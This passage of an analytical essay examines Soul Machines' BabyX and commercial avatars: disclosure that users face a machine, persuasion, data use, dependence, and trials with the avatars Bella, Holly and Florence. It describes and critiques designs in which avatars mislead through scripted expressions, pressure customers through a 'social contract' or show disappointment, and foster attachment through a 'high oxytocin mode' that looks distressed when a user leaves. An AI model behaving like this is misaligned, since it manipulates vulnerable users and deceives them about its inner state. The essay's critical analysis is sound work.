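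He also points to details that are hard to separate from living tissue. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. BabyX reduces all its chemistry to eight levels. Seth adds that a virtual body should be enough if computation is enough for consciousness, but that a real one may be necessary otherwise. This weakens the appeal to Damasio, who links feeling to the survival of a living body.

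Seth admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains, in their physical workings as well as their software. He says nobody should try to create consciousness for its own sake, because a conscious machine might suffer. Sagar's stated hope of making an electronic consciousness is hard to reconcile with that advice.

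Seth gives a reason to object to the scolding even if BabyX never feels anything. He warns that people who keep ignoring apparent distress risk "brutalising our own minds", an idea he traces back to Kant. But if they instead care about machines that feel nothing, they may neglect people and animals that do. His warning about brutalisation resembles Knott, Sagar and Takac's concern about real babies, and both lack the same evidence, a study of whether people who mistreat BabyX become harsher towards anyone else.

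## Commercial avatars: disclosure, persuasion and dependence

Soul Machines kept BabyX away from the public, but anyone with a webcam could end up talking to one of its Digital People. Sagar accepted that such avatars could deceive people, manipulate them or make them dependent, and said his company would avoid all three. Soul Machines also published an ethics policy, which is undated but cites work from 2020.

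### Telling users that they face a machine

When Lee asked whether AI should carry markers that distinguish it from people, Sagar answered, "Yes, 100%." He said his company did not try to make fully photorealistic models that fool people, and that anyone who did would have to keep users "continuously aware" that they were not looking at a real person. He told Thought Economics it was important "to never fool the user". In Techopedia's *What This Leading Scientist Says We Should Know About Humanized AI*, he gave deepfakes as the example to avoid, because they look just like real video.

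Soul Machines set a rule for its avatars: "Don't try to fool your user that you are a human." In 2021 Knott, Sagar and Takac described the policy as a ban on deploying agents that pretend to be real people. The published rule is narrower, because it appears among the principles for an avatar's dialogue. It covers an avatar that claims to be human but may not cover one that only looks human.

Sagar wanted Digital People to look fairly real. He told Lee that a cartoon doctor would feel inappropriate and that human signals make an avatar a more compelling communicator. He also looked forward to virtual reality in which meeting a digital person would have "the fidelity of a real experience". People can recognise a cartoon without a label, but the closer an avatar comes to Sagar's goal, the more a notice is needed to avoid deceiving users, who may skip or forget it.

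An avatar can also follow the disclosure rule and still talk as if it had a life. In *A Digital Human for Delivering a Remote Loneliness and Stress Intervention*, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) tested a Soul Machines avatar named Bella with people who knew it was software. The researchers had given Bella personal remarks to make, because people grow closer when both sides confide. One participant disliked hearing Bella talk about contacting a friend that day, and found it weird that the avatar was "pretending to be real". Another reminder that Bella was software would not have resolved this complaint, which was about the pretending itself.

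Knott, Sagar and Takac wrote that in trials of their avatars they often found users who worried that they had hurt an avatar's feelings, or who bonded with it in some way. They gave no numbers and did not say what they had told these users beforehand. Still, people who test a company's avatar presumably know it is an avatar, so disclosure alone probably does not prevent these reactions.

Viljoen and Day (2024) found similar reactions when they interviewed 15 people about robots and avatars in general for *Social robot or digital avatar, users interact with this AI technology*. When a conversation flowed, users forgot they were dealing with a machine. One reached out to touch an avatar's hair on the screen. Another claimed "a bit of a spiritual connection" after spending a lot of time with an avatar. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest Sagar was right to ask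 that users remain aware throughout that they are dealing with a machine, and not just get a notice at the start.

European law requires less than that. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Users must be told by their first interaction, but the article does not require later reminders. It also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, which would matter for an avatar that reads faces through a webcam.

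Seth goes further than either Sagar or the Act. In his October 2026 essay for Nautilus, he argues that nobody should be allowed to release fake people. He cannot think of a situation in which it is defensible for an avatar to be indistinguishable from a person. He expects scammers to target older people, and he fears that everyone else will stop trusting what they see. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people" would exploit our fears and anxieties to control us.

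Seth was writing about Tavus's product Griffin, not about Soul Machines. Bella's users complained of a robotic voice and unfocused eyes, so Bella would not have passed as human. Seth also accepts that some humanlike behaviour may be useful, so he and Sagar agree about where to stop. But Seth describes how easily a company can go past that point. At a conference nearly a decade ago, he heard a firm propose recording interviews with Holocaust survivors for German schoolchildren. The firm then suggested generating answers that the survivors had never given, and finally making digital copies of dead parents and children. Soul Machines wrote that it aimed to make its systems "as humanlike and human-centred as possible", and it set no limit on their realism.

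### Does a face make a machine more transparent?

Sagar also argued that a realistic face could make a machine more honest. He compared voice assistants to HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which watches people through a lens and responds only with a voice. Users of such a "black box" cannot see whether it is paying attention or has understood. People talking face to face get this information constantly. If a colleague says "yes, great" but looks withdrawn, the other person can ask what is wrong.

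His best example, which he gave to Techopedia, was a production-line robot called Baxter. Its makers put a pair of eyes on a small screen, and the eyes turned towards where its arm was about to move. People saw this and got out of the way.

Baxter's eyes were useful because they showed what the arm would do next. The expressions of a Level 2 Person, the version with the brain model switched off, are much less closely tied to what is happening inside it. Under the rule "if user is angry, be worried", a worried face shows the user that the software has classified him as angry, so he can correct it if he is only tired. But the face does not reveal any worry, because the system has none. A user who reads it as he would read a friend's face will know less about the machine than if he had heard only a voice.

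Soul Machines avatars in university research had similar limits. *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness* (Loveys, Sagar and colleagues, 2021) used an avatar named Holly. The researchers sorted its lines by hand into categories such as compassion and joy, which determined its expressions. Before speaking, Holly often looked towards the top right of the screen "as if thinking", although the researchers had already written its answers. They had a good reason to script the emotions, since they wanted participants in the same condition to see the same ones. But the upward glance, unlike Baxter's eyes, was misleading. Sagar himself told Techopedia that an avatar's behaviour should convey real information and not be a gimmick.

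A Digital Person with more of BabyX's brain model might come closer to Sagar's ideal, because its face would depend partly on a changing internal state. But a bank customer mostly needs to know whether the avatar is steering him towards a product that suits the bank, and whether it will store his reaction. Its facial expressions can't tell him either, though an explanation might. Soul Machines listed the ability to ask "Why?" only as a principle it might consider adding.

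### Florence and the "social contract"

The World Health Organization put a Soul Machines avatar named Florence on its website in September 2020 to help people stop using tobacco. *Development of a Virtual Human for Supporting Tobacco Cessation* (Loveys, Lloyd and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Florence asks visitors how often they use tobacco and whether they are ready to quit. It then helps them choose a date, suggests that they tell as many people as possible, and gives them the number of a local quitline. Its replies come from a script, which keeps the health advice accurate.

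Sagar told Thought Economics that a digital person turns a visit to a web page into "more of a social contract". He said people feel more compelled to do something when they are dealing with another person. A smoker who tells Florence that he will quit on Monday may feel that he has given his word, and he would probably feel less bound by a date he had typed into a form.

The published evidence does not test this. Between April 2021 and April 2022, 115 users from 49 countries filled in an optional survey after talking to Florence. Of the 114 who answered the question about quit plans, 50 said Florence had helped them make one, and 37 said it may have. Loveys and colleagues call the 50 a majority, but they are 44%. People who gave up halfway through the conversation never saw the survey, and seven respondents mentioned that they did not smoke. The researchers did not check whether anyone quit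 or compare Florence with an ordinary web page, and they say its efficacy still needs testing.

If the social contract does work, it should also work for a lender. A customer who has told a friendly avatar that she is interested in a larger loan may find it awkward to back out, just as the smoker finds it awkward to light up. Most smokers who seek out Florence already want to quit, so the pressure helps them do what they have chosen, but if the customer doesn't need the loan, the pressure helps only the bank.

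Soul Machines addressed this risk in its ethics policy, but it worded some rules much more firmly than others:

| Subject | Rule | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Keep the user's goals in mind, and drop a topic that does not interest the user | Aim |
| Human help | Let users who run into trouble move to a human agent | Aim |
| Camera and microphone | Obtain explicit consent | Commitment |
| Emotional and personal data | Do not pass one client's user data to another client | Commitment, with exceptions |
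| Deletion | Forget a user's personal data on request | Commitment |
| Excluded work | No applications for weapons manufacture, pornography, gambling, the smoking industry or political disinformation | Work it does "not want" |

The sales rules are the weakest part. The company was still "exploring" how to build them into its software. An avatar could also obey both rules and still look disappointed when a customer says no, and knowing the customer's goals could even help it aim its pitch better. A rule against using displays of hurt or disappointment to change a buyer's mind would have addressed this more directly.

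Soul Machines' rules on data are firmer. The company acknowledged that it could record "subtle (perhaps even unconscious)" emotional responses, and that this information would be very valuable for targeting products. It promised not to move such data between clients, except in cases such as adding to a user's medical or educational record, and to give clients only anonymised data unless the user gave special permission. But it planned to use what an avatar learned about a person in later conversations for the same client. A bank's avatar could therefore record which offer had made a customer hesitate and raise it again next time, without the bank ever needing to see the raw data.

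Sagar described the excluded work more broadly than the policy did. He told Thought Economics that the company chose not to work with "politics, sex, weapons and things like that". The radio station 95bFM's programme note for *Making "Digital Twin" AI w/ Mark Sagar* (2021) mentions a recent decision to limit who could use the technology, and "the grey area that creates". High-interest lending, which is not on the list, is one possible grey area because it can do as much damage to a household as gambling.

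Soul Machines mostly regulated itself. Sagar chaired its ethics committee, which included Cross and Knott and reported to the board every quarter. The company discussed outside audits of AI companies but decided that publishing its own dialogue principles was enough scrutiny for the moment. Its *Trust & Safety* page told users to report inappropriate content to the avatar's owner first, and to Soul Machines if the owner did not respond. This is a reasonable way to catch an avatar that swears at people but a poor way to catch manipulation, because a customer who is swayed by an avatar's sad face may never realise there is anything to report.

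### Loneliness and dependence

Sagar told Thought Economics that "you cannot create any dependency". In the same answer he recommended digital people for dementia care, where they could keep a patient's brain engaged when no human carer was available. He would have preferred a human, but said the economy had made one-to-one care unaffordable. He also said that a digital therapist, unlike a real one, "can see you whenever you need".

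Constant availability benefits someone who panics at three in the morning, but it could also lead a person to depend on an avatar. Soul Machines wrote in its policy that it valued human company more, but that AI could provide companionship when humans were not available. It did not say how anyone would recognise dependence. It could, for example, have tracked whether users were seeing less of their friends, or set a number of hours a day at which a human would check on them.

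The technology also included a "high oxytocin mode", which seems designed to strengthen attachment. In this mode, an avatar's face becomes more distressed when the user leaves the camera's view and happier when the user returns. Loveys and colleagues, including Sagar, wrote that this could help build a bond. BabyX behaves in much the same way, which makes sense for a model of an infant. But a companion that looks upset whenever a lonely user gets up to leave is hard to reconcile with a rule against dependency. Bella did not use this mode in the trial because the researchers had switched off its virtual nervous system.

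Elizabeth Broadbent, a University of Auckland psychologist, ran the Bella trial with Sagar and others in 2020 and 2021. They recruited 30 people at high risk from COVID-19, of whom 22 were aged 70 or over and the rest had a medical condition. Participants were to spend at least 15 minutes a day with Bella for a week. Half began at once and half waited a week, so the researchers could compare the groups. Six dropped out, two because the Wi-Fi in their retirement village was too slow.

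Among the remaining 24, Bella had no significant effect on loneliness. The trial was too small and short to be conclusive, and its participants were not very lonely at the start. On average, they rated Bella's help with loneliness at 4.1 out of 7. The researchers excluded older people whose test scores suggested cognitive decline, so the trial is not evidence for Sagar's suggestion about dementia.

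One of Bella's features might work against dependence. On the first day of a "kindness challenge", Bella asked participants to contact an old friend or relative, and all 20 who reached this exercise did so. Encouraging people to contact their friends is much less worrying than trying to keep them talking to the avatar. However, the researchers did not measure dependence, and a week would have been too short for much of it to develop.

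The trial with Holly was larger. In 2019, 198 adults in Auckland, mostly students, each spent 15 minutes exchanging personal information with the avatar. The questions progressed from the person's name to the last time they felt lonely. Some participants saw an emotionally expressive face, some saw a neutral face, and others saw a black screen and heard only a voice. The voice was either emotional or neutral.

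The face helped women but not men. On a scale from 0 to 100, women's average loneliness afterwards was 14 with the neutral face and 27 with the black screen. Men reported average stress of 18 with the black screen, 34 with the neutral face and 33 with the emotional one. Loveys and colleagues caution that a male avatar might have produced different results. Even so, their findings cast some doubt on Sagar's general claim that people communicate best with a face, since men may find a disembodied voice more relaxing. The study also covered only one conversation, so it provides very little evidence about what happens when someone talks to an avatar every evening for a year.

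A third study, *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human* (Loveys, Antoni and colleagues, 2023), gave 38 stressed women one session of stress management from an avatar, a human therapist on a video call or an online manual. The women were about equally satisfied with all three, but those with the human therapist reported more rapport and trust than those with the avatar. The therapist had to follow the same script, so her advantage did not come from better advice. Sagar co-wrote all of these studies and Soul Machines made the avatars, which makes the unflattering results more credible.

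Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks that digital companions are the wrong answer to loneliness. He does not single out Soul Machines. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he accepts that a companion can ease loneliness briefly, but argues that its user is no less alone. He and his co-authors object that companies market products that cannot feel anything as caring, and design them to hold people's attention. They also consider it disrespectful to offer older people a substitute that nobody would think desirable for the young.

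Sparrow says that every interaction with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human. This is too strong as a general rule, because talking to an avatar at three in the morning doesn't replace a visit, and Bella prompted people to ring their friends. He is more persuasive about institutions. A nursing home that has bought avatars may hire fewer carers, and a government may put off paying for more. Sagar took the shortage of carers as a reason to build digital people, whereas Sparrow thinks governments should fix it. The Bella trial also casts some doubt on whether avatars would save staff time, because the two nursing-home residents who completed it needed a caregiver's help to use the avatar.

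### After the receivership

Soul Machines planned to keep users' personal data on its own servers, where clients could benefit from it without seeing it. By the time the company went into receivership in February 2026, Sagar and Cross had left, so the ethics committee had lost its chair and another member. There appears to be no published account of what has happened to the data, or of whether a buyer would have to honour the company's promises about it. The ethics policy does not mention a sale or insolvency, though the company had separate policies on privacy and data retention.

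A failed AI company can sell its user accounts. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), in The News International, reported in December that the sale of Character.ai, a chatbot company, covered 21 million user accounts along with the platform and its models. State regulators were objecting ahead of a court hearing. Character.ai is a different kind of business, and its sale does not show what the Soul Machines receivers will do. Soul Machines had promised to forget any user who asked, but a former user who wants that now would presumably have to ask the receivers.
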